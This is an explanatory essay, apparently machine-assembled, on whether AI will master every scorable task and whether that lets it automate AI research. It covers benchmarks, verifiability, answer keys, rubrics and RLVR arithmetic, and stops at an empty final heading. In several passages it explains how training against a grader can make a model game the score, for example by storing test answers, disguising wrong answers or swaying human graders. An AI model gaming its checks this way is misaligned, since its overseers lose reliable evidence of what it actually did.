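# Whether AI will master every task that can be scored, and what that implies for automating AI research

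## The argument and its terms

Many people who forecast AI progress expect AI systems to do well, sooner or later, on any task whose results someone can score, and they think AI research is close enough to such a task for AI systems to take it over. AI research here has the broad sense that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* gives to "AI R&D": scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the report came out of a workshop it hosted in July 2025.)

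In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave such a task to an AI agent, which is an AI model that can run programs and act on the results. The agent started with the code for training a small language model. It changed the code, trained the model for a fixed time, and used a single score to choose its next change. The score was the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Karpathy measured it in bits per byte. If the model gives probability p to an unseen text B bytes long, the loss is −log₂(p)/B, and lower is better. A model that gave every possible byte equal probability would score 8. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy then applied those changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained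 11% faster. The whole program was 630 lines long, while the code behind a leading commercial model is orders of magnitude bigger.

### Terms

An *eval* is a task, or a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the result. One example is "train this model for a fixed time and report its loss on these texts". A *benchmark* is an eval that is published and kept unchanged so that different systems can compete on it. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns Karpathy's set-up into a benchmark. Each competing system gets 100 experiments, and each experiment trains a model for up to 600 seconds on one GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models. The systems try to reduce nine quantities, including the model's size, training time and memory use, and a result counts only if the loss stays below 1.05 bits per byte. The starting program had 50.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers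 inside a model), and the best entry reduced this to 13.2 million.

The *grader* is whatever assigns the score. In Karpathy's case it is a short program that computes the loss. It can also be a proof checker, a human examiner or another AI model.

A *reward* is a score that training uses to make some behaviour more likely. The loss in Karpathy's loop was not a reward for the agent, because only the small model changed. If a company ran thousands of such loops and adjusted the agent to repeat the kinds of actions that had led to a low loss, the loss would become a reward.

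A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Researchers lower a tiny model's loss in the hope that the same changes will improve a large and useful one. *PostTrainBench* (2026) also uses a proxy. It gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model that could only continue text, then scored them by the model's result on a particular benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' makers had released. On one benchmark, which tests whether a model can call outside software correctly, an agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while the official version got 67%. The official version also has to do everything else its users want, so the agent's 89% is poor evidence that it made the better model.

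A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalls that an eval drawing on human exams was an extremely bold idea in 2021 and was saturated within three years. According to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how developers test their models, they also use benchmark results to decide what data goes into a model and which version to release.

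### Three premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems will come to do well on any task that has a score.
2. AI research, or enough of it, has a score.
3. Skill on the scored versions carries over to the research that matters.

So AI systems will be able to do AI research.

The argument needs the third premise because the scored version of a task is nearly always a proxy. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), separates two questions about such a proxy. The first is how much of a gain found on a small model remains on a large one. The second, which ronbodkin calls "validity", is whether a gain that holds on the large model, by the same measure, is worth much to anyone. Karpathy's 11% is evidence only about the first question, and only for a small increase in model size. An expensive training run can settle the first question. Validity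 is harder to establish, because it requires seeing how the result performs in use over time and ruling out that the system gamed the measure.

The conclusion is only about what AI will be able to do. The premises don't establish when AI will gain these abilities or how much they will cost. Predicting whether research would then speed up, and by how much, requires further assumptions about computing power and the work that remains for people.

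"Do well" is also ambiguous. An exam has a top mark, but no one knows the best possible result in a contest to build the smallest model above a given quality. Doing well there has to mean beating the starting program, the other entrants, or skilled people with the same budget. Only the comparison with skilled people bears directly on whether AI systems could replace researchers.

### What "any" covers

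The strength of the first premise depends heavily on how "any task" is read. On the narrowest reading, it means any fixed benchmark now published. A long record supports that claim, and saturation is common enough that *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of Epoch AI's benchmark builders, takes it as a starting point. But the premise in this form implies little about research. A system could top all nine lists of *Auto-Research Arena* and have shown only that it can make a small language model smaller, faster and cheaper.

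A broader reading takes in any task with a cheap automatic grader, whether or not anyone has published it. This is roughly Karpathy's own position. Agents, in the words that Kahn quotes, can take on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Karpathy then adds metrics that have a cheaper proxy, such as the training of a smaller network, and the addition is a large one, since every proxy brings the third premise in with it. The "verifier's law" of the AI researcher Jason Wei, from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), belongs here too, with the sensible limit that the task must be possible to solve. (A program can grade guesses at coin tosses in no time at all, and no system will ever get more than half of them right.)

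On the widest reading, the first premise covers any test that anyone could design. One such test would put an AI system in charge of a laboratory's research for two years and have a panel compare the results with those of a rival laboratory under human direction. The second premise then needs little argument, because one can always test research ability by having the system do research. But the first premise now already contains the conclusion, so anyone who doubts that AI systems will be able to do AI research will doubt, for the same reasons, that they will pass that test. It is also unclear how much a test can cover. Epoch AI's benchmark builders discuss whether there can be a benchmark for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

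The middle reading is the one worth arguing about, because it goes beyond the record of past benchmarks without assuming the argument's conclusion.

### Two senses of "score"

The same care is due to the word "score", which has to mean the same thing in the first premise and in the second.

*Auto-Research Arena* uses "scored" in a strict sense, to mean that a program measures the result in minutes without relying on anyone's opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) use the word much more loosely in *TASTE* because they wanted to measure judgement about AI safety research, where, they write, many questions have no verifiable reward. Their benchmark consists of 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model scores a point when it prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their marks, and the benchmark includes only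 labels they felt strongly confident about. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

Both benchmarks produce a number, so research proposals "can be scored" in some sense, but the number in *TASTE* records which proposals looked better to experts before anyone had done the work. If the evidence for the first premise comes from chess, proof checkers and training loops, and the evidence for the second comes from benchmarks like *TASTE*, then the first premise covers only tasks with a strict score, while the second shows only that research has at least a loose one. The argument then fails, because nothing follows about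 research that has only a loose score.

There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to use the strict sense throughout and show that enough of AI research has a strict score. The argument then depends more on the third premise, because strict scores tend to be further from what people want. The other is to use the loose sense throughout. The first premise then needs its own evidence, from tasks where grading is slow or graders disagree.

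Cindy Wu and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated this point publicly in November 2026. Patel had argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI systems have done best. Wu objected on X that improving on a metric involves defining it, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy concepts into metrics that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) with a list of what he called verifiable proxies. The first was loss on unseen text, and others included how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

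The list is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has any metrics, but a weaker answer to Wu's actual point. Loss on unseen text is a strict score in every respect. The relativity test has a clear enough criterion for success, but each trial requires somebody to train a new model on old books, and a failure gives little indication of what to change. Past success on measures like loss is weak evidence of progress on measures like the relativity test.

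### Where the idea came from

Ronak Upadhyaya's undated essay *Moneyball, Moore's Law, and the Inevitability of AI Progress* contains one of the most general statements of the first premise. Upadhyaya wrote it after OpenAI's model o3 did unexpectedly well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and predicts that current methods "will inevitably exhaust any formal evaluation framework". The program AlphaZero mastered chess by treating the rules of the game as a target to optimise, and Upadhyaya sees the AI industry as a "meta-AlphaZero" that can do the same for any field where people can specify and measure success.

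In that picture, an industry masters the tasks, using its researchers, its money and its willingness to change methods. This is a weaker claim than one about AI systems left to themselves, and Upadhyaya makes it conditional on enough resources and effort. The evidence is one striking result and an analogy with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law became a goal for the whole semiconductor industry, and when overheating blocked one route, engineers found others, such as putting several processors on a chip. But the analogy also shows that an industry can keep up its measure while one of the things buyers valued it for falls behind, since transistor counts went on rising after heat had stopped clock speeds from rising with them.

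Upadhyaya's essay also describes a limit, the "Polanyi boundary", between tasks that reduce to a formal metric and tasks that don't. The name refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Scientific intuition is one of the essay's examples of a task that doesn't reduce to a metric. If that is right, the second premise is doubtful for the parts of research that depend most on judgement.

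Yao, an AI researcher, expressed a similar view of benchmarks in April 2025. For years, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, produced agents whose skill in one domain did not carry over to another. OpenAI used it to master the video game Dota but never came close to getting an agent to navigate the web. Yao had the same problem in 2019 with an agent for text-based games, which needed millions of training steps to improve at one game and was no better at the next. Yao argues that these agents lacked the general knowledge a model picks up from huge amounts of text and the freedom to reason in words before acting. Together with scale, these make a "recipe" that works on software, mathematics and much else. A researcher's new method might improve performance on one task by 5%, Yao writes, while the next general model improves it by 30% without being designed for that task.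 People respond by making harder benchmarks, and the recipe solves those sooner each time.

So the hard work moves from solving benchmarks to defining them, which reverses the field's habits. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations when Yao wrote, while the report on the translation benchmark where it first showed strong results had about 1,300. Yao wants the change because AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and passed the bar exam, yet the economy looked much as before. Yao calls this the "utility problem" and blames the way evals work. They usually run without human involvement, though a customer service agent has to talk to the customer. They treat each task as separate, though a software engineer gets better at a company's code by working on it for months. Yao thinks the recipe is guaranteed to succeed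 under assumptions like these. A run of past successes can't support a guarantee, but the diagnosis holds without one. Yao accepts something close to the first premise and finds the weakness in the third.

The essay also casts doubt on the second premise. If defining the test is now the hard part of AI research, then automating that research means automating the definition of tests, which raises the question of how to score that work. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) attempts to provide a score. It gave nine AI models three hours each, with $100 for their own running costs and another $100 for trial runs, to build an evaluation of other AI models. It uses fixed public scores as the reference and compares the agents' work with a much simpler method, sampling questions from existing public sources. This makes part of the work of defining tests gradable, but people still had to decide which reference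 scores a good evaluation should match.

### Who disputes what

Supporters such as Patel and Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argue that AI research has enough good proxies, and that skill spreads far enough into work that is harder to check, for all three premises to come true within years. Opponents such as Wu argue that most of the research is creating a measure worth optimising, so an AI that succeeds on ready-made measures still hasn't done the main job. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative but dispute how much follows from capability alone, because they think how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace.

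## What makes a task verifiable

On its middle reading, the first premise covers every task with a cheap automatic grader. How many tasks that includes depends on what a grader must be like before its scores are any use. Wei's verifier's law is the best-known answer. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei calls the relation proportional, which can only be a figure of speech, because neither quantity has a unit. The substance lies in the five conditions that Wei attaches to the law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*:

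1. People agree on which answers are good.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. The grader can check many answers at once.
4. The score has little noise, meaning that it follows the real quality of an answer closely.
5. The score is graded, so it can rank many answers to one problem instead of only passing or failing each.

One of Wei's examples meets all five criteria. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Everyone agrees that smaller is better. A program can instantly check that the eleven fit without overlapping, and can check thousands of arrangements at once. The program measures the outer hexagon's size, which is exactly the quantity to be minimized, and a slightly smaller hexagon gets a slightly better score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, works on problems of this kind.

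Most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, since the answer to a single question is either right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging over many questions solves this, because a model's share of correct answers on 500 problems can rise gradually. But averaging doesn't help when the goal is to settle one open problem, because a thousand failed proofs of the same conjecture all score zero, even if one was nearly right.

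Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. It is therefore much stronger evidence that AI systems come to solve checkable tasks than that they will do worse on the rest.

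### Cost and gaming

Two further conditions matter in the dispute over AI research. One is the amount of resources each check requires, which can be large even when the check is fast. A car crash test is over in under a second, and a manufacturer could run a hundred at once, but each one destroys a car. Checks that each take little compute also add up when training needs a great many of them. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the GPU sat almost idle while ordinary processors ran the proof checker on every step. Running more checkers alongside each GPU solved this. A laboratory that has to train a large model for every check can't solve the problem so easily.

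*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating a task is safe only if an AI system can do the work for less than a person's wage and the cost of checking the work stays below a limit. The paper gives thalidomide as one example of what goes wrong when the checking requirement isn't met. Chemists could make the drug before biologists could verify its long-term effects, and it turned out to cause birth defects.

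The other condition is resistance to gaming. Suppose a teacher tests sorting programs by running each of them on the same ten lists. If students write their programs in good faith, the results reliably show which ones work, so the score has little noise. But a program that only stores the ten sorted lists also gets full marks, and it can't sort anything else. Wei's noise condition concerns the answers a solver would give anyway, while resistance to gaming concerns the answers it finds when it searches for a high score, as reinforcement learning does. If storing the lists is easier than sorting them, training that rewards full marks will make storing them more likely, even if nobody intends to deceive.

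### Solving and checking

A completed sudoku grid is correct if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and the original clues are unchanged. Verifying this takes 27 short checks and a look at the clues. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 empty squares, which can be filled in 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them. But as grids get larger, the time needed to solve them grows exponentially in the worst case for every known method, while the time needed to check a solution grows only in proportion to the number of squares.

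Computer scientists express this with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the reverse is true was still an open question on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Most researchers expect that it is not, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

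The Chinese portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) describes an answer that was hard to find and easy to check. It reports that an internal OpenAI model settled whether Landau–Siegel zeros exist, a question in number theory that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The model's proof took eight pages, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green cut it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman wrote that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests that P and NP differ. But this proof is weak evidence for that, because the formal question is about how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with size, and one theorem has only one size. An AI system can also be useful without solving the worst cases. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, separates the formal conjecture from the looser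 idea that whatever people can check efficiently they can also compute efficiently, and argues that AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits of the looser idea.

The gap between finding and checking answers shows up in AI models' performance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models' accuracy at judging solutions with their accuracy at finding them. Models had a larger advantage as judges on sudoku, a logic puzzle called 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems. The advantage was smaller for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which the paper attributes to the lack of a shortcut for checking. But computer scientists have known a modest shortcut since the 1970s. Applying both sides of the equation to a random column of numbers and comparing the results takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. How checkable a task is therefore depends partly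 on which checking methods people have found and which the grader uses. In web research, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how often models called tools such as a search engine. On most of the tasks, finding an answer took more calls than checking one, and the gap widened as the questions got harder.

A reliable checker can make up for an unreliable solver. Suppose a model gets each attempt right with probability p = 0.05. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or 99.4% for a hundred attempts. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses this formula to explain why a perfect checker is so valuable. The checker picks out the right answers, while a majority vote may choose a common wrong one.

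Small errors in the checker quickly make this unreliable. If it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then out of the hundred attempts it will accept about five right answers and nearly five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is only slightly more likely than not to be correct. The odds are worse if the solver has learned to produce wrong answers that pass.

Some tasks take as much work to check as to do, such as Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

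One of Wei's examples of an easy check is doubtful. Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A layperson can see that the pages load and the photographs appear, but can't tell from the screen whether the site protects its users' passwords or would survive a hundred times the traffic.

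### Programs that halt

NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so saying that checking is easier than solving within NP nearly repeats the definition. It doesn't show how many of the tasks people care about have solutions that are quick to check.

Halting programs are the standard example of a task that is easier to do than to check. A program halts if it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. If someone had a checker that was always right, they could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program either way. *Program Verification* (2007), a set of teaching notes, points out that the same result rules out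 a fully automatic method of proving programs correct in all cases, since such a method would have to establish that they stop.

A customer who orders a program that halts can insist on one whose loops all count down from a fixed number, or on a proof that comes with the code, and reject everything else. Requiring the producer to supply this evidence makes the checker's job easier. *Program analysis is harder than verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) concludes that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody else has supplied.

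This reply works well for halting because so many programs plainly halt. It works less well for a property such as "contains no security hole". The customer can still ask for simple code, but an attacker can write code that only looks simple. The checker has to rule out every hole, because an attacker needs only one. A second AI system could look for holes, and each one it reported would be easy to confirm by carrying out the attack. If it reported none, the code could still contain a hole that the search missed.

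How hard an answer is to check depends on who produced it and what they were trying to do. A reviewer can catch many of the honest mistakes in a scientific paper in a small fraction of the time it took to write, but would catch far fewer mistakes that the writers had planted and disguised. Training against a grader can lead a model that started out making honest mistakes to make something like disguised ones, because training reinforces whatever answers the grader accepts, including wrong ones.

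### Whether a right answer exists

Majumdar's paper sorts tasks by how far the available information determines the output. Let X be the input to a model and Y the output it should produce. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain the output is, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how many of those bits the input resolves. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is the task's "reliability ceiling". The shortfall from 1 has two parts, 1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ, where δᵣ comes from information that exists but that the model lacks, and δᵤ comes from taste or judgement that has no fixed value.

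Suppose any of eight responses to a request is equally likely to be the right one, which makes three bits of uncertainty. The wording of the request narrows them to four. A document the model hasn't seen would narrow them to two, and the choice between those two is a matter of taste. Each step accounts for one of the three bits, so R*, δᵣ and δᵤ are each one third.

A task is *fully verifiable* if both gaps are zero, as with arithmetic, formal proofs or code with a complete specification. It is *ideally verifiable* if only δᵣ is above zero, as in medical diagnosis, where more tests can help. It is *unverifiable* if δᵤ is above zero, as in creative writing. Majumdar proves that no fixed checker can be right every time on unverifiable tasks, because the set of good answers changes from one evaluator to the next while the checker is given only the task and the answer. Having many good answers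 would not by itself rule out a perfect checker, since a checker can accept a whole set of them.

A task can count as fully verifiable under these definitions even if no general method can check its answers. A program's code determines whether the program halts, so the halting problem counts as fully verifiable, yet no general checker for it can exist. Majumdar allows for this in part, noting that an answer the input fully determines may still be intractable to compute. The classification captures the first of Wei's conditions, that there is a right answer to agree on, but not speed, cost or resistance to gaming. It also depends on how the task is worded. "Write a good story" is unverifiable, but "write a story that this editor will buy" comes much closer to having a definite answer.

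### How far to trust a pass

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking a claim in eight tiers, ordered by soundness and resistance to gaming. A check is sound if passing it guarantees that the claim is true. It resists gaming if a system can't pass it without establishing the claim.

| Tier | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the claim people care about |
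| II | Running tests | Inputs outside the tests |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Anything the instruments don't measure, and why the result occurred |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
| V | Stand-in reward or trained grader | Cases unlike the grader's training data |
| VI | Human expert | Errors that mislead the expert |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or activity logs | Whether the agents are right |
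| VIII | An AI model's own opinion | Nearly everything |

Ding and colleagues surprisingly rank human experts below trained graders, because a system can influence a person's judgement. But they concede that a trained grader is a model too and can be gamed. During training, a system can make millions of attempts and find the grader's blind spots, whereas an expert reads a few dozen answers. For a legal argument or a medical opinion, most people would rightly put experts above trained graders, reversing tiers V and VI.

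The most useful point in the account is that the tiers apply to single claims, not to whole systems. For example, an AI system may translate a conjecture into formal language and then prove it. The proof has passed a check at tier I, but the translation may be supported only by a model's opinion. Ding and colleagues warn that the credibility of the soundest claim tends to carry over to the others.

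### Six tasks compared

Each rating below is a rough judgement about a task together with the check named in brackets.

| Task and check | Agreed truth | Fast | Many at once | Low noise | Graded score | Low cost per check | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof (proof checker) | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code with tests (test suite) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
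| Legal brief (court's ruling) | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Novel (readers' ratings) | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Business plan (the firm's profits) | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| New scientific concept (use by later researchers) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

The last four tasks are all hard to check, but for different reasons. Investors broadly agree that more profit is better, and profit is a finely graded score, but it takes years to arrive, each plan gets one trial, and luck affects the result as much as the plan does. A novel takes only a few days to read, and is hard to score mainly because readers want different things. A scientific concept can be judged only after other people's work shows what it is good for. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists did not accept that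 continents move until the 1960s.

A task's ratings depend on which check is used. An investor can read a business plan in an hour, fairly cheaply, but a plan can pass that check by being persuasive. Splitting up a task can make part of it easier to check. A clerk or a program can quickly confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, though it is harder to judge whether the argument is good.

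### Making a task easier to check

Wei observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the checking in advance. The simplest case is an *answer key*. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that checking a bare final answer to a contest mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, but a key reduces the check to a single comparison. RLVR relies heavily on such keys. But somebody must already know the answer, so the method doesn't work for open questions, and a key leaves the reasoning unchecked, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound derivation. Keys also leak into the text that models learn from. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which researchers rebuilt a well-known set of school mathematics problems with fresh questions, and models' accuracy fell by up to 8%.

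*Test suites* do the same job for code, and they don't require anyone to have written a correct program first. They don't cover inputs that nobody thought to test, or qualities such as readability that running the code doesn't reveal. Where no suite exists, an AI model can write one from the instructions and then look for code that passes. But if the model misreads the instructions, its tests and code may share the mistake.

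A formal proof that a program is correct covers every input, and a proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical argument. People still have to check that the statement being proved is the intended one. When OpenAI published a machine-checkable proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about fifty years, the checker confirmed that each line followed from the one before. *ai solves 50 year old maths problem* explains that people still had to confirm that the theorem was the one mathematicians had meant.

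Checking a proof written in ordinary prose is a much bigger job. *Even more on AI and math* gives a researcher's first-hand account of receiving an AI-written proof of a problem in their own field that had resisted years of attempts. The researcher could neither see the intuition nor keep track of the notation, and AI found no faults when asked to look for them. Eventually, proving the result afresh seemed easier than checking the proof.

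*Rubrics* are written lists of criteria, each worth a set number of marks. They replace one broad judgement ("is this a good replication of the paper?") with many narrow ones ("does the code use the stated data?") on which graders are more likely to agree. PaperBench, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues describe, grades AI systems' attempts to replicate machine learning papers, using rubrics that the papers' authors approved. A rubric omits whatever its writers didn't think of or couldn't put into words, so a legal brief can satisfy every item without convincing anyone. Differences of taste also remain, because a rubric reflects one group's preferences and measures how well the answer fits them.

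*AI judges* are models that grade other models' answers, often with a rubric. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several AI models certify that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. A judge with a search engine can look up many facts, but to certify that an idea is new, it has to establish that nobody has had it before, which is another claim that something does not exist.

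AI judges are fast and cheap, and can give graded scores to thousands of answers at once, so they meet the conditions that human graders fail. But their scores are still noisy and can be gamed. Ding and colleagues report that AI judges favour answers based on their position in a list, their length and whether the judge itself wrote them, and that in one recent evaluation the judges' accuracy was below 55%. In an earlier chemistry project, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

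Developers still use these softer signals alongside the strict ones. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning combined verifiable signals with preference feedback, which is based on which answers people or models rate higher.

Another approach is to train the solver to produce work that is easier to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained models to convince a weaker checker. People also found the resulting reasoning easier to check. The method favors correct answers over merely convincing ones only if the checker learns to detect solutions that are convincing but wrong, and training it to do so requires problems with known answers.

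## Why tasks with a score tend to be mastered, and the exceptions

Developers use scores to improve AI models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### One training step

Suppose the problem is a contest question in mathematics whose answer is 204, and the grader gives 1 point for that answer and 0 for any other. A typical training step goes like this:

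1. The model writes a group of 16 solutions. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The grader scores them. Say 2 are right and 14 are wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score, 2/16 or 0.125, from each score. The right solutions now have 0.875 and the wrong ones −0.125.
4. The program divides these numbers by the group's spread (its standard deviation), which is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. Researchers call the results advantages. Here they are 2.65 for each right solution and −0.38 for each wrong one.
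5. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right solutions slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less so, in proportion to the advantages.

The advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where rᵢ is the attempt's score, and r̄ and s are the average and spread of the group's scores. The last step adjusts the model's parameters to increase Σ Aᵢ log p(yᵢ), where p(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the whole solution yᵢ.

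The grader checks only the final answer, so the step also reinforces any detour in a solution that ended at 204. But a useless detour appears about as often in wrong solutions as in right ones, so over thousands of problems the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. A useful habit, such as checking the arithmetic, appears more often in right solutions, so it becomes more common.

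Versions of the method differ in steps 3 and 4. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and leaves out the division. In the example, a right solution then gets 1 − 1/15 (0.93) and a wrong one gets −2/15 (−0.13), which are the numbers from step 3 multiplied by 16/15. Dividing by the spread makes more difference, because it gives extra weight to rare successes. With the division, a lone success among 16 attempts counts 3.9 times as much as a success in a group where half succeed, compared with 1.9 times without it.

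### When every attempt fails

If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, by Majumdar's formula for repeated attempts.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
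| 1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

In the last row, the model learns from only about one group in 600. Bigger groups would help, but it would take nearly 17,000 attempts at the same problem to get back to an 81% chance of at least one success. So even with a cheap and reliable grader, a task is trainable only if the model sometimes succeeds at it.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to problems the model almost always solves. At a 99% success rate, only 15% of groups contain a failure to compare with the successes. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems the model solves only some of the time.

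A developer can supply these successes by starting with easier versions of a problem. Suppose a problem has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.01% of the time. If the developer provides the first three steps, the model has to do only the last, and 81% of groups of attempts contain a success. Once the model gets that step right 90% of the time, the developer stops providing the third step, and the model's chance of finishing is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. By the time the model has to do all four steps, it gets three of them right 90% of the time, so its chance of solving the problem is still 7%. This method requires someone who can provide the early steps or a series of simpler problems, which is much easier for school mathematics than for a question nobody has answered.

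Partial credit requires only a grader that can check each step separately, not a worked solution. In the same problem, 81% of groups would contain a correct first step, and the model could start learning from that. However, the model might learn to earn points on the easy steps without ever finishing the problem.

A stronger starting model helps with every problem. With the same grader and training method, raising p from 0.01% to 1% makes useful groups 93 times as common. This fits Yao's account of why the older game-playing agents learned so slowly.

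### New skill or sharper old skill

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds skills to a model or mostly makes it more likely to give the responses it already tended to give, an effect called *distribution sharpening*.

Sharpening replaces the probability p(y) of each response with one proportional to p(y)^α, where α is greater than 1. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. With α = 4, these become 87%, 11% and 2%. If A is right, the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 87% without anyone checking an answer, but if B is right, it falls from 30% to 11%. Training on a task reward can instead make each probability proportional to p(y) × exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how close the model stays to its original probabilities. With β = 0.25, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others raises B's probability from 30% to 96%.

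Some evidence supports the sharpening explanation. Mittal and colleagues cite methods that favour a model's likelier responses without further training and do well on reasoning problems. They also cite work arguing that models can improve after training on spurious rewards. To compare the two explanations, they trained three small open models on mathematics with the same procedure, rewarding either a correct answer or a high probability under the original model.

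With rewards for correct answers, the model Qwen2.5-3B reached 66.9% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With sharpening, which pushes a model towards its most probable responses, it reached 63.5% but fell to 19.6% as training continued. The most probable responses tend to be short, because each extra word multiplies a response's probability by another number below one. On harder contest problems with a stronger model, the sharpening methods that need no training did worse than ordinary sampling, and rewards for correct answers did best.

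So a task reward does something that sharpening can't do reliably, at least in small models and in mathematics. The experiments measure how often a single attempt is right, so they don't settle whether the trained models can solve anything the originals never could. Even in the formula with β, the reward only multiplies the starting probabilities, so a response that starts at exactly zero stays there, but a language model gives hardly any response a probability of exactly zero. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a million to one in two, the model has gained a new skill for all practical purposes.

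The dispute matters for forecasts because, as Mittal and colleagues point out, gains from pure sharpening would level off at a point that depends on the starting model. Having a grader for a particular task would then matter less than it appears to, but this would not refute the first premise, since developers keep building better starting models.

AI's general capabilities began improving faster at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning may have helped, though developers were changing much else about their models in the same years.

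### The record

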